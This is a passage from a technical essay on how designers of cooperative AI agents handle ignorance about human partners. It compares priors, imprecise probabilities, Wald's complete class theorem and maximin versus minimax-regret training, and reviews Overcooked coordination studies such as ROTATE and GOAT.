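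Maximum entropy has the same problem if the designer applies it to whole sequences of actions. The essay *the zen of maxent as a generalization of bayes updates* cites Jaynes's "poorly informed robot", which gives every sequence of N outcomes a probability of 1/2ᴺ and keeps predicting each outcome with probability 1/2 whatever it sees.

Carnap preferred a prior that allows learning. For a partner who makes three moves, it gives equal weight to each possible number of left moves, then divides each number's weight among the sequences with that many left moves.

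| Partner's three moves | Equal weight on every sequence | Carnap's prior |
|---|---|---|
| All left | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Each sequence with two moves left | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| Each sequence with one move left | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| All right | 1/8 | 1/4 |

Under Carnap's prior, the probability of another move to the left is 2/3 after one such move and 3/4 after two. Under a prior that gives every sequence of moves equal weight, it stays at 1/2. Both priors could be called neutral, since each spreads its weight equally, though over different things.

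Carnap later proposed a range of such priors, with a number λ that sets how slowly they respond to evidence. If a partner has k possible actions and has taken one of them s times in S moves, the probability that the next move is the same action is (s + λ/k) / (S + λ). If a partner who can go left, go right or stop has gone left on all ten moves so far, the probability that the next move is also left is 0.85 when λ is 3 and 0.35 when λ is 300. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that critics find any particular value of λ arbitrary. A designer who chooses one is making an assumption about how regular people's behaviour is.

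### Giving more weight to simple policies

Most people would expect a partner who has gone left nine times to go left again, and would think it odd to plan for one who goes left exactly nine times and then right. A simplicity prior makes that preference precise. In Ray Solomonoff's version, every computer program that produces a given sequence of actions adds 2^(−n) to the weight of that sequence, where n is the program's length in bits.

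Suppose the shortest program for "always left" is 5 bits long and the shortest for "left nine times, then right" is 12. If these programs supply nearly all the weight, "always left" starts out 2⁷ = 128 times as probable. Nine moves to the left fit both patterns equally well, so the odds that the tenth move is also left are still 128 to 1.

Supporters of this prior argue that it favours structure without favouring any particular kind. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) presents it as a general way to learn that assumes only that the world has some structure. Lattimore and Hutter proved that, under this prior, some algorithm beats random guessing on large enough problems, though they call the result "extremely weak". No computer can calculate the prior exactly, so programs can only approximate it.

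The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes the measured complexity by at most a fixed amount, which matters little for long sequences. Lattimore and Hutter note that it can matter a lot for short ones, and an agent usually has to choose its first moves after seeing very little.

A simplicity prior over partners has the further problem that a habit a short program can produce is not necessarily common among people. Many cooks might bring a dish when their partner looks busy, but a program that recognises "busy" could be long. Simplicity also doesn't settle which side people take in the corridor, since keeping left and keeping right are about equally simple. The prior helps an agent learn from a partner's behaviour, but it cannot replace information about which conventions people use.

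### Keeping a set of priors

All the approaches so far end with a single prior. A designer could instead keep every prior that the evidence allows and prefer none of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares this set of priors to a committee whose members each hold a definite opinion. The statistician Peter Walley developed the approach at length in a 1991 book.

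The best defence of using a set of priors is that a single probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Suppose one designer has watched a thousand people in the corridor and seen half of them keep left, while another has watched nobody. If the second designer applies the principle of indifference, both assign a probability of 1/2 to keeping left, but only the first has evidence for it. With sets, the first designer might keep only priors close to 1/2, and the second might allow anything from 0.2 to 0.8.

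Robust Bayesian analysis, which the statistician James Berger helped to develop, applies this idea by checking whether a conclusion holds across a range of priors. Let p be the probability that the partner keeps left. Keeping left earns p on average, keeping right earns 1 − p, and stopping earns 0.6. Stopping is best if p lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so a designer whose priors all fall in that range can choose stopping without settling on one prior. If the range runs from 0.2 to 0.8, each of the three actions is best for some prior in the set.

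The choice of prior matters less in a longer game. In the ten-round game with fixed habits, different priors can lead to different choices only on the first guess, which is worth at most one match.

However, the set must leave out some priors. If it contains every value of p from 0 to 1, the agent can never narrow it down, because some prior in the set leads to each belief the agent might hold after seeing the evidence. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Walley accepted it as the consequence of starting from complete ignorance, and observed that priors close to complete ignorance could still produce reasonable conclusions.

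Suppose the agent allows any prior probability from 0.1 to 0.9 that its partner has the left habit, and partners depart from their habit in 20 per cent of rounds. After one move to the left, the range becomes 0.31 to 0.97, and after two it becomes 0.64 to 0.99, so the left habit is now more likely than not under every prior in the set. But the limits of 0.1 and 0.9 did not come from the observed moves. With a lower limit of 0.01, two moves would not have been enough to make the left habit more likely under every prior.

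New evidence can also make a set of beliefs wider, an effect called dilation. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a customer wants onion or tomato soup, and only the partner can see the order. The partner signals by going left or right, but the agent has no idea which side means onion. Before the signal, the probability of onion is exactly 1/2. If the partner goes left, the probability of onion becomes the probability that left means onion, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The same is true if the partner goes right.

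The philosopher Roger White used a similar example to argue that dilation counts against sets of priors, since a signal the agent can't interpret should leave its belief at 1/2. Defenders of sets of priors reply that the signal would be excellent evidence to anyone who knew the convention, and that the wide range of beliefs reflects the agent's ignorance of it. An agent with a single prior that gave the two conventions equal probability would stay at 1/2, as if the signal carried no information.

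A set of priors also leaves open how to act when its members disagree. The philosopher Adam Elga imagined two bets on a coin of unknown bias, offered one after the other. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. The first bet has an expected loss under some priors and the second has one under others, but anyone who accepts both is certain to gain 5. Elga argued that no rule for choosing with sets of priors could require accepting at least one of the bets. Others found a rule that does, and Elga conceded the point, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics find that the rule gives counterintuitive results in other problems.

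### Doing without probabilities

Because the principle of indifference leads to contradictions, some philosophers give up numerical probabilities in cases of real ignorance. Keynes denied that every probability has a numerical value, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*. Norton agrees that alternatives deserve equal treatment when there is no reason to prefer one, but denies that equal treatment means equal probability.

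In Norton's alternative, a completely ignorant person gives the same degree of support, I, to every claim that might or might not be true. "The partner keeps right" has support I, and so does "the partner keeps right and moves over early". Probabilities cannot work like this, because the probability of keeping right is the sum of the probabilities of keeping right early and late. Norton's degrees of support do not add in this way, so dividing the cases more finely does not change them, and the contradiction between 1/2 and 1/3 disappears.

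Without a prior, the designer cannot calculate an average reward, because U(π, β) needs a probability for each partner. The designer would need another way to compare policies, such as looking at the worst result each could produce. Most designers are also not completely ignorant about partners, since they have watched people cook and know, for example, that most will try to make soup. Even a designer who refuses to assign probabilities must decide which partners to consider, and leaving one out can have much the same effect as giving it a probability of zero.

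### Every sensible policy fits some prior

Wald's complete class theorem makes it harder to avoid priors altogether. *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (Wald, 1947) studies decision procedures without assuming that anyone knows the probabilities of the possible situations. It considers all the procedures that are best on average for some prior. Under fairly weak conditions, for any procedure outside that class, there is one inside it that does at least as well in every situation.

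Here, each situation is a partner policy. A policy for the agent is admissible if no other policy does at least as well with every partner and better with at least one. In the simplest version of the theorem, every admissible policy is a best response to some prior over a finite list of partner policies. This version requires that the agent can choose between its own policies at random. It also requires that the set of average rewards the agent can achieve is bounded and includes its own limits, which is true in any game with finitely many actions and a fixed maximum length.

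In the corridor, each policy can be written as a pair of rewards, first with a partner who keeps left and then with one who keeps right:

| Policy | Rewards | Best response when p is |
|---|---|---|
| Keep left | (1, 0) | at least 0.6 |
| Stop | (0.6, 0.6) | from 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Keep right | (0, 1) | at most 0.4 |

If these pairs are points on a graph, choosing at random between two policies gives average rewards on the line between their points. The possible rewards therefore form a convex region. An admissible policy lies on the region's upper-right edge, where a straight line can touch the region without cutting through it. The slope of that line gives the relative weights of the two partners, which become a prior when scaled to add up to 1. With more partners, a plane or hyperplane replaces the line.

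Whether a policy is admissible can depend on whether random choice is allowed. If stopping earned only 0.4, neither keeping left nor keeping right would beat it with both partners, but tossing a coin between them would, because that earns 0.5 with each. Stopping would then be inadmissible, and no prior would make it the best response.

In reverse, the theorem needs a condition: a best response to a prior is always admissible if the prior gives every partner on the list a positive probability, but it may be inadmissible if some partner has probability zero. If the agent is certain that its partner always goes left, "always left" and "start left, then copy" both earn the maximum of 10 in the ten-round game. With a partner who always goes right, "always left" earns 0 and "start left, then copy" earns 9. "Always left" is therefore inadmissible, even though it is a best response to that prior.

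The theorem is weaker for an infinite list of partners, where some admissible policies are best only in the limit of a sequence of priors, or for weights whose total is infinite. It also does not guarantee that training produces an admissible policy. A badly trained neural network may do worse with every partner than another network the designer could have trained.

### What "prior-free" can still mean

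A strict Bayesian would say that the designer has a prior whether or not anyone writes it down. Jaynes drew this lesson from Wald's work, arguing that once a problem is fully specified, the prior is the only rational basis for choosing among admissible decisions. An agent that stops for everyone in the corridor behaves as though p lay between 0.4 and 0.6, so the designer might as well ask whether that range is plausible. Bayesians disagree about where the prior should come from. Jaynes thought the available information should determine it, whereas the statistician Leonard Savage allowed two reasonable people with the same information to hold different priors.

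They also have a reply to the complaint that a single probability hides the amount of evidence behind it. A designer can put a prior on p itself. Lassiter (2019), in *Representing credal imprecision*, considers such hierarchical models as an alternative to sets of priors. Suppose one designer has watched a thousand people and another has watched nobody. Both may expect the next person to keep left with probability 1/2. If the second designer treats all values of p as equally likely, seeing that person keep left raises the probability for the following person to 2/3, while the first designer's estimate hardly moves. The two designers learn at different rates because their evidence differs, although they make the same choice at the first meeting.

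An imprecise-probability theorist can accept Wald's theorem and reject the conclusion that the designer has a prior. The theorem shows that some prior fits a policy already chosen, but not that the designer believed that prior or had any evidence for it. For stopping in the corridor, the prior isn't even unique, since any value from 0.4 to 0.6 fits.

A prior that fits one choice also need not fit the next. The economist Daniel Ellsberg showed this with bets on coloured marbles, and the same problem can arise when people choose between doors. Suppose that 30 of 90 people use the left door, and the other 60 use the middle or right door in unknown proportions. A robot earns 1 if it is waiting at the door that the next person uses. Its designer might prefer the left door to the middle one, because the left door's chance of success is known to be 1/3. If the robot could cover two doors, the designer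 might prefer middle and right to left and right, because the chance of success with middle and right is known to be 2/3.

The first preference implies that left is more probable than middle, and the second implies the opposite, so no single prior fits both. Many people in experiments have shown this pattern, though some studies find it less common than researchers once thought. A strict Bayesian would call it a mistake, but an imprecise-probability theorist would call it a reasonable preference for known odds and conclude that a designer can choose sensibly in each case without one prior that accounts for all the choices.

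A method can therefore be called "prior-free" in the sense that the designer supplies no probabilities when choosing the policy, but not in the sense that the policy suits every distribution of partners equally well. The designer can work out which priors would make the chosen policy best and compare them with what is known about people. When the plausible priors favour different policies, as they do in the corridor if p could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, the designer needs another rule for choosing, such as one based on the lowest reward or the largest regret.

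## Average reward, worst case and regret as measures of robustness

A policy that suits one partner often fails with another, so a designer who wants an agent to do well with many partners has to decide how to measure performance across them. The partner family is the set of partner policies the agent should be prepared for. The designer can judge a policy π by its average reward, worst-case reward or worst-case regret across the family.

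The average reward is Σ w(σ) · J(π, σ), where the designer fixes the weights w(σ) in advance and usually makes them equal. This is the Bayesian target U(π, β) with the weights in place of the prior.

The worst-case reward of a policy π is the lowest J(π, σ) across all partners σ in the family. The maximin policy maximises this worst-case reward.

Regret is the reward lost with a given partner compared with the best response to that partner:

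R(π, σ) = J*(σ) − J(π, σ),

where J*(σ) is what the best response earns. The minimax regret policy makes the largest regret in the family as small as possible. In both of these rules "worst" refers to the partner and not to luck, because J is already an average over the chance events in a game.

Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, made the worst-case rule part of a general theory of decisions, and Savage (1951), in *The Theory of Statistical Decision*, reformulated it in terms of regret. Savage later turned against such rules. In *Foundations of Statistics* (1972), he lists minimax rules among "ill-founded" devices and argues that careful study of admissible policies leads back to personal probabilities.

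### One table, three answers

Suppose A and B are experienced cooks with different conventions, and N is a novice. The agent can commit to A's convention, commit to B's, or stay flexible, which is slower but works fairly well with both A and B. It can also toss a coin before the game to decide which convention to commit to.

| Policy | With A | With B | With N | Equal-weight average | Lowest reward | Largest regret |
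|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to A | 10 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Commit to B | 0 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Stay flexible | 6 | 6 | 1 | 4.33 | 1 | 4 |
| Toss a coin between A and B | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 5 |

Staying flexible has the highest average reward. It also has the smallest worst-case regret, which is 4. The best possible rewards with the three partners are 10, 10 and 2, and staying flexible earns 4, 4 and 1 less than these. No random mixture of policies has a smaller worst-case regret.

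The maximin policy never stays flexible. If the agent could not randomise, staying flexible would be best by this measure too, because its lowest reward is 1, against 0 for either commitment. But tossing a coin between the commitments guarantees 2, and any probability of staying flexible would lower the reward with the novice, which is already the lowest. The maximin policy therefore earns one point less with each expert than staying flexible would, and one point more with the novice.

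The average reward depends on how many partners of each kind the designer includes. If the population contains three identical novices instead of one, either commitment averages 3.2 and flexibility only 3. The lowest reward and the largest regret stay the same, because they depend on which partners are in the family and not on how often each appears. Using them therefore avoids the problem with the principle of indifference, where splitting one case into several changed the answer, but it also lets a single unusual partner decide the result.

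Regret has a different weakness in that a policy's largest regret depends on which other policies are available. Suppose the designer discovers a way of coaching the novice that earns 12 but earns nothing with A or B. The largest regret from staying flexible rises to 11, while the largest regret from committing to A stays at 10. This reverses the ranking of the two policies, although neither policy's earnings have changed. Critics of minimax regret regard this as a defect. A defender could reply that the discovery is relevant because it shows how badly the agent was serving the novice.

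### A partner who makes every policy fail

A saboteur is a partner with whom every policy earns 0, such as the one in Overcooked who stands in front of the serving point for the whole game. Adding a saboteur makes the lowest reward of every policy 0, so the maximin rule ranks them all equally, including a policy of doing nothing. The average reward of every policy falls by a quarter, so their order by average doesn't change. Regret with the saboteur is always 0, because even the best response earns nothing, so the minimax regret policy also stays the same.

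Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023) preferred regret for this reason in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, which studies an agent in an unknown environment. The worst-case environment could be one where all rewards are zero. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) applied the same reasoning to unknown partners in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*. They also kept maximin as an option by assuming that no partner is "degenerate", meaning that with every partner, at least two of the agent's policies earn different rewards.

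That assumption removes the tie, but a nearly useless partner can still largely determine the maximin policy. Suppose committing to A earns 0.1 with the saboteur and everything else earns 0. The maximin policy then commits to A about 99 per cent of the time, and its expected reward with B falls to about 0.1 out of a possible 10. Regret with this saboteur is at most 0.1, so the saboteur has no effect on the minimax regret policy.

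### The prior as an opponent's move

Maximin and minimax regret each correspond to a prior, even though neither appears to use one. Villin and colleagues find this prior by imagining a game between the agent and an opponent, conventionally called nature. The agent chooses a policy π and nature chooses a prior β over the partner family, neither seeing the other's choice. The agent receives U(π, β), which nature tries to minimise.

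If nature could see the agent's policy before choosing the prior, it would put all the probability on the partner with whom that policy does worst, because an average can't be lower than the smallest number in it. The policy that does best against such an opponent is the maximin policy. If the agent saw the prior first, it would play the best response to it. Under certain conditions, neither side gains anything by moving second.

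The proof needs finite numbers of states, actions, time steps and partners. The agent then has finitely many deterministic policies d, and any policy that randomises is equivalent to following each d with some probability φ(d). The expected reward is

U(π, β) = Σ Σ φ(d) · β(σ) · J(d, σ),

where the sums run over the policies d and the partners σ. This is linear in the agent's probabilities when nature's are fixed, and linear in nature's when the agent's are fixed. John von Neumann's minimax theorem applies to any such game and gives

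max over π of min over β of U(π, β) = min over β of max over π of U(π, β).

Both sides equal a single number, the value of the game. Nature's solution is the least favourable prior, the one under which even an agent that knew it would earn the least reward. The maximin policy is a best response to this prior, so the complete class theorem's link between sensible policies and priors holds here too. The same proof works for regret, with nature maximising average regret.

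In the table without the saboteur, the least favourable prior for reward puts all its probability on the novice, and the value is 2. For regret, any prior that excludes the novice and gives A and B each a probability of 40 to 60 per cent is least favourable, and the value is 4. Few designers would believe any of these priors. If A and B were equally common and more than half of all partners were novices, committing to either convention would earn more on average than the flexible policy that minimises maximum regret.

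Training an agent for the least favourable prior is not always enough to find the maximin policy. Committing to A is a best response to that prior because it earns 2 when the partner is certain to be the novice, but it earns 0 with B. Kleine Buening and colleagues stress that the maximin policy may have to be a particular mixture of several best responses. Training for one fixed prior, however pessimistic, guarantees the agent's performance only under that prior.

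The least favourable prior is not always neutral either. Kleine Buening and colleagues looked for it in a standard problem where an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown chances of paying out, and later rewards count for less. With a discount of 10 per cent per step, the prior they found gave slightly more weight to very high and very low chances than a uniform prior does. It changed with the discount and the number of machines. In other tests, with 16 possible environments, the minimax policy had a much lower worst-case regret than the best response to a uniform prior. The idea of protecting a Bayesian agent this way goes back at least to *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret* (Androulakis and Dimitrakakis, 2014).

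### Computing the policy and the prior together

Villin and colleagues search for the solution with gradient descent-ascent, which alternates between slightly improving the policy and slightly changing the prior to make the agent's task harder. The prior starts with equal weights on all partners. At each step, the algorithm measures the agent's reward with each partner, subtracts a small multiple of that reward from the partner's weight, and adjusts the weights so that none is negative and they add up to 1. The agent then trains with partners drawn from the new weights.

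For example, suppose the agent currently stays flexible and earns 6, 6 and 1 with A, B and the novice N. If the multiple is 0.03, the weights change from a third each to 0.28, 0.28 and 0.43, so the agent meets the novice more often. The regret version adds a multiple of the regret instead. The regrets are 4, 4 and 1, so the weights change to 0.36, 0.36 and 0.27, and the agent meets the novice less often.

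The regret version also requires J*(σ), the reward of the best response to each partner σ. The designer usually has to estimate it by training a separate agent for every partner, which takes a lot of compute when the family of partners is large. If that training stops too early, the estimate is too low, and the calculated regret understates how much the agent could improve with that partner.

Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that the method approaches a solution, in a limited technical sense, when the list of environments is finite and the policy has a simple form. No comparable guarantee exists for deep neural networks, which can settle on a poor policy or produce one that keeps changing as the weights change.

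### The Prisoner's Dilemma experiment

Villin and colleagues first tested the method on a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma, which is small enough for exact calculation. In each round, the players earn 4 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns 0.

The agent trained with copies of itself and with nine simple strategies, including constant cooperation, constant defection and copying the partner's last move. The researchers then tested it with 512 random variations on those strategies.

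| Agent | Training: average | Training: lowest reward | Training: largest regret | Test: average | Test: lowest reward | Test: largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Minimax regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 |
| Equal weights | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 |
| Self-play | 7.25 | 0.47 | 10.19 | 6.49 | 0.86 | 9.65 |

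On the training partners, each of the first three agents scored best on its own target, as the theory predicts. No agent can earn more than 3 against a constant defector, and the maximin agent earns that by defecting. It also earns only 3 with a copy of itself, when mutual cooperation would have earned 12, so its regret is 9. The equal-weights agent learned a policy close to cooperating until the partner defects. Against a constant defector, that policy earns 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the others, for a total of 2.

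The maximin agent also never learned how to respond to cooperation, because nature's prior concentrated on the constant defector and the agent got almost no practice with cooperative partners. Villin and colleagues point out that another policy could probably match its worst-case reward with less regret.

### The cooking experiment

The second test used Collaborative Cooking, a version of Overcooked in which players make tomato soup and see only the area around them. Villin and colleagues trained ten partners in small groups and gave them different preferences, such as how much they valued other players' rewards. They trained another ten in the same way for testing. Every agent trained for 40 million time steps, and the scores below combine two kitchens and are averaged over three runs.

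| Agent | Training partners: average | Training partners: lowest | Training partners: largest regret | New partners: average | New partners: lowest | New partners: largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 266.9 | 225.3 | 266.0 | 195.7 | 66.0 | 266.4 |
| Minimax regret | 232.0 | 144.3 | 230.7 | 172.2 | 65.1 | 248.2 |
| Equal weights | 209.7 | 96.8 | 357.6 | 151.4 | 33.6 | 327.1 |
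| Self-play | 124.8 | 15.7 | 460.8 | 117.4 | 6.7 | 367.5 |

The maximin agent beat the equal-weights agent even on the equal-weights average over the training partners, by 266.9 to 209.7. The equal-weights agent trained to maximise exactly that average, so its training must have stopped well short of the best policy. The better results for the worst-case targets in the table therefore do not clearly show that they are better targets.

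Villin and colleagues suggest that changing the weights works like a curriculum, giving the agent more practice with partners it is still failing with. Their learning curves fit this explanation. In one kitchen, the equal-weights agent never learned to work with at least one of its training partners, and its lowest score stayed close to 0. At least part of the maximin agent's advantage therefore comes from how training proceeded, not from a better definition of robustness. A longer equal-weights run, or one that started from the trained maximin agent, would help to show how much each contributes.

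The maximin agent was trained to maximise its lowest score, but with new partners that score was only slightly higher than the minimax regret agent's (66.0 against 65.1). In a third set of tests, with partners from an existing benchmark, the maximin agent also had the smaller worst-case regret (118.0 against 187.1). The researchers suspect that their estimates of the best responses were too inaccurate for the regret method to work properly. No people took part in either experiment.

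### ROTATE and competent partners

Villin and colleagues chose among partners that already existed. An adversary that can create partners is more powerful, and if it aims to lower the agent's score, the easiest way is to create a saboteur. Having the adversary maximise the agent's regret instead does not fully solve this.

*ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) shows how maximising regret can favour choices that hurt both players, using a game in which each player makes one choice. If the partner chooses X, both players earn 5 whatever the agent does. If the partner chooses Y, both earn 1 if the agent chooses A and 0 if it chooses B. The agent's regret with X is always 0, because it earns 5 either way. If the agent chooses A with probability p, its regret with Y is 1 − p. A partner that maximises regret will therefore choose Y whenever p is below 1, although both players always earn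 less with Y than with X.

Their remedy is to reward the partner for competence as well. The partner maximises

R(π, σ) + λ · J*(σ),

where λ sets how much its reward with its own best response counts. In this game, X scores 5λ and Y scores 1 − p + λ, so any λ above 1/4 makes X the better choice. Wang and colleagues also prove a general lower limit on the competence of the partner that maximises this sum. If λ = 1, its reward with its best response is at least halfway between the lowest reward that any partner achieves with the current agent and the highest that any pair can achieve.

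A partner can still satisfy this condition and sabotage the agent. For example, a robot cook in a narrow kitchen might work well until someone comes too close, then stop for the rest of the game and block the way. The best response to this robot keeps its distance and never triggers the stop, so the robot counts as competent. If the agent comes close, the robot blocks the kitchen and the agent's regret is large. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, describe a related problem in which partners learn a secret handshake and sabotage anyone who fails to complete it. A much cruder form of sabotage is to leave the play area. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) measures how often partners trained to score badly with one another do this, and reports that its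 method produced the behaviour less often than two earlier methods.

ROTATE therefore measures regret and competence from the middle of games as well as from the start. It takes situations that arise when the partner plays with the agent and checks how well the partner could do from there with its best response, a check that a cook who has blocked the kitchen fails. It also takes situations that arise when the partner plays with its best response and continues them with the agent, so the partner can no longer use a completed handshake to identify who it is playing with.

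Training alternates between two stages. The designer first freezes the agent and trains a new partner, together with its best response, to maximise this combined score. The agent then trains with all the partners so far, each equally often. Wang and colleagues chose equal weights because some regret is unavoidable when partners have conflicting conventions, and concentrating on the worst partners could leave the agent stuck on problems it cannot solve.

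The sabotage problem appeared in a five-round test game where either player could end play at once for a reward of −1. In over a third of the possible situations, partners trained only on regret from the start of the game ended play almost every time. ROTATE's partners almost never did. Rewarding competence only from the start helped less, and even with a λ of 5 the average probability of sabotage was 0.21.

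For the main tests, Wang and colleagues prepared between 9 and 13 competent artificial partners per task, none of which the agents had encountered before. The tasks were the five standard Overcooked kitchens and an apple-collecting game. Minimax Return, one of the rival methods, trains partners to make the reward as low as possible. The right-hand columns show each agent's score with its worst partner, as a percentage of the estimated best possible score with that partner.

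| Kitchen | ROTATE: average score | Minimax Return: average score | ROTATE: worst partner | Minimax Return: worst partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 175.1 | 107.9 | 34% | 28% |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 251.7 | 258.6 | 56% | 64% |
| Coordination Ring | 115.5 | 77.9 | 42% | 26% |
| Forced Coordination | 107.0 | 36.3 | 47% | 16% |
| Counter Circuit | 83.2 | 64.6 | 39% | 31% |

In four of the five kitchens, training for the worst case did not produce the best worst-case result. The exception was Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook can make soup alone, so an agent benefits from learning to work without help. In Forced Coordination, where neither cook can make soup alone, the agent can learn nothing from partners who refuse to help. ROTATE also had the highest average of the seven methods in four kitchens and in the apple game, although its lead over the next best was small in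 Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination.

The study used imitation humans, built by behaviour cloning, instead of live players, and these tests gave a less decisive result. ROTATE had the highest average in only two of the five kitchens. Its advantage was consistency. It never scored below 61 per cent of what the imitation human scored with a copy of itself, while CoMeDi, a strong rival, fell to 43 per cent in Asymmetric Advantages.

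More cooperative training partners did not always produce a better agent. In Counter Circuit, the agent did best with new partners when the reward for competence was moderate. A higher reward raised its score in training but lowered it in testing, presumably because very accommodating partners gave it less to learn. Even with this reward, two of the 30 partners that ROTATE generated in the apple game did nothing.

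### An adversary limited to a model of cooperative play

Chaudhary and colleagues prevent sabotage by limiting what the adversary can create. Their method, GOAT, trains a generative model on 100,000 recorded games between artificial agents trained to cooperate in varied ways. As in TALENTS, the model turns a short list of numbers (16 in GOAT) into a partner's actions. New lists produce new partners, many of which blend strategies from the recordings.

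The researchers then freeze this model. The adversary controls only the 16 numbers fed into it, and learns to choose numbers that produce partners with whom the agent has high regret. The agent learns to cooperate with these partners. GAMMA, the earlier method that TALENTS outscored, uses the same kind of model but draws the numbers at random, so it does not focus training on the partners the agent cannot yet handle.

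Forty people recruited online each played six rounds, one with each of six agents. The study used Counter Circuit and a harder kitchen in which players can make soup from either onions or tomatoes. In the harder kitchen, GOAT scored 38 per cent more than the previous best method. In Counter Circuit, its score did not differ significantly from that of GAMMA or of an agent trained directly with the original population. The researchers think all three were close to the maximum score there.

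These are results with real people, which neither Villin and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues have. But the reported statistics need caution, because one comparison has a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁸⁰, which is hard to obtain from 40 people unless the test counted many measurements from the same game as independent. The comparison with GAMMA supports the adversarial search as a whole, not regret in particular.

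A separate simulation compared regret with the worst case. The researchers had the adversary minimise the agent's reward instead of maximising its regret, and kept everything else the same. The resulting agent did worse with an imitation human in the harder kitchen than the agent trained with regret. Its adversary had mostly stayed in one region of the model, where some partners stood still in a corner, while the adversary that maximised regret kept moving to new strategies as the agent improved. The experiment also shows that a model trained only on cooperative games can still produce a useless partner, so freezing the model does not guarantee competent partners.

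### What each restriction assumes about people

Each of these methods excludes some partners, which amounts to an assumption about how people behave. Villin and colleagues' condition is the mildest, since it requires only that the agent's choices make some difference. A person who blocked the serving point for a whole game would violate it. Such blocking is rare, but some participants in the 2019 *Overcooked* trial did get in the agent's way.

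ROTATE assumes that a person could still do well with the right partner after the agent has put them in an awkward situation. This excludes someone who gives up after a collision or leaves to answer the phone. Excluding such people is sensible if they are rare or if nothing can help them, but an agent that has never encountered one may keep waiting for them to deliver a soup. ROTATE's generated partners also react only to the current state of the game, whereas people remember what the agent did earlier and adjust to it.

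*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) replaces competence with rationality, requiring every generated partner to be a best response to some other player. It criticises ROTATE and GOAT for not offering a complete framework against sabotage. Wang and colleagues reply that a partner can satisfy this requirement and still sabotage the agent in situations that the other player never reaches. The requirement is also hard for people to meet. A novice who occasionally forgets the dishes can be a useful partner without being a best response to any player.

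GOAT assumes that people's strategies lie within the range of the artificial agents in its recordings, or close enough for the model to produce them. When calculating regret, it also assumes that a partner's score with a copy of itself can stand in for the score of the best response, which would take too long to find for every generated partner. This works for all-round cooks but not for specialists. Two copies of someone who only delivers soup earn nothing, because neither cooks, so the estimated regret with that partner is never above zero. The adversary is therefore not rewarded for generating such a partner, even if the agent works badly with people who prefer to deliver.

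## The argument for robustness across partners, premise by premise

Papers on human-AI coordination usually give the argument for diverse training partners in a sentence or two. Written out in full, it has five premises:

1. The best policy for the agent depends on its partner's policy.
2. The designer has no justified probability distribution over human policies.
3. A designer in that position should prefer a policy that does well across a family of partners to one tuned to a single model of a person.
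4. The family includes policies close enough to those of real people.
5. Training against a diverse population finds a policy that does well across the family.

If all five hold, the designer should train the agent against a diverse population.

### Published versions of the argument

Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, use the argument to motivate a method of generating varied training partners. They write that, from a Bayesian perspective, designers who "do not have a prior on what the human policies look like" should train the agent to be robust and able to work with a diverse set of policies. They cite a machine-learning textbook for this but give no derivation. Elsewhere they justify premise 4 by saying that a more diverse population is more likely to cover most human behaviour.

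Villin and colleagues also assume that "no information is available about the teammates at test time", but conclude that the agent should prepare for the worst prior over its training partners. They point out that recreating the partners an agent will meet requires both a diverse pool and a prior over that pool, and that researchers often neglect the prior.

Zhao and colleagues also depart from equal weights, by choosing difficult partners more often. They argue that an agent trained equally often with every partner may concentrate on the easy ones, who bring in most of the reward, and neglect the difficult ones. In the simplest version, the chance of choosing a partner is inversely proportional to the agent's current score with that partner. An agent that scores 6 with each of two experts and 1 with a novice would then play three-quarters of its training games with the novice. Always choosing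 the most difficult partner would amount to searching for the maximin policy, so the method approximates the worst-case rule even though the paper's motivation is Bayesian.

### Which steps are Bayesian

Premise 1, that no single policy is a best response to every partner, is a fact about the game. If one policy were, the prior would make no difference. Premise 2 is about evidence. A strict Bayesian can accept that nobody has measured how common each human policy is and still hold that the designer cannot act without a prior.

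Bayesian reasoning supports only part of premise 3. Tuning an agent to one model of a person amounts to giving that model a probability of 1, which is hard to defend if the designer doubts the model. Spreading probability over several models is more reasonable. But to decide which policy does well across them, the designer needs either a prior over the models or a further rule such as maximin or minimax regret.

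A Bayesian doesn't strictly need several models at all. After a history h, a partner drawn from the prior β takes action b with probability

σ̄(b | h) = Σ β(σ | h) · σ(b | h).

This formula defines a single partner policy, σ̄, and the agent can expect the same reward with it as with a partner drawn from β. In the corridor, where each player chooses once, a model that keeps left half the time prepares the agent just as well as a population in which half the partners always keep left and half always keep right. But in the ten-round matching game, the single model would have to remember its first move and repeat it. A cloned model that reacts only to the current state can't do that. It would choose between the two moves with equal probability every round, and the agent would learn that watching its partner is useless. A population has the advantage of easily giving partners lasting habits, so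 the agent has something to learn about them.

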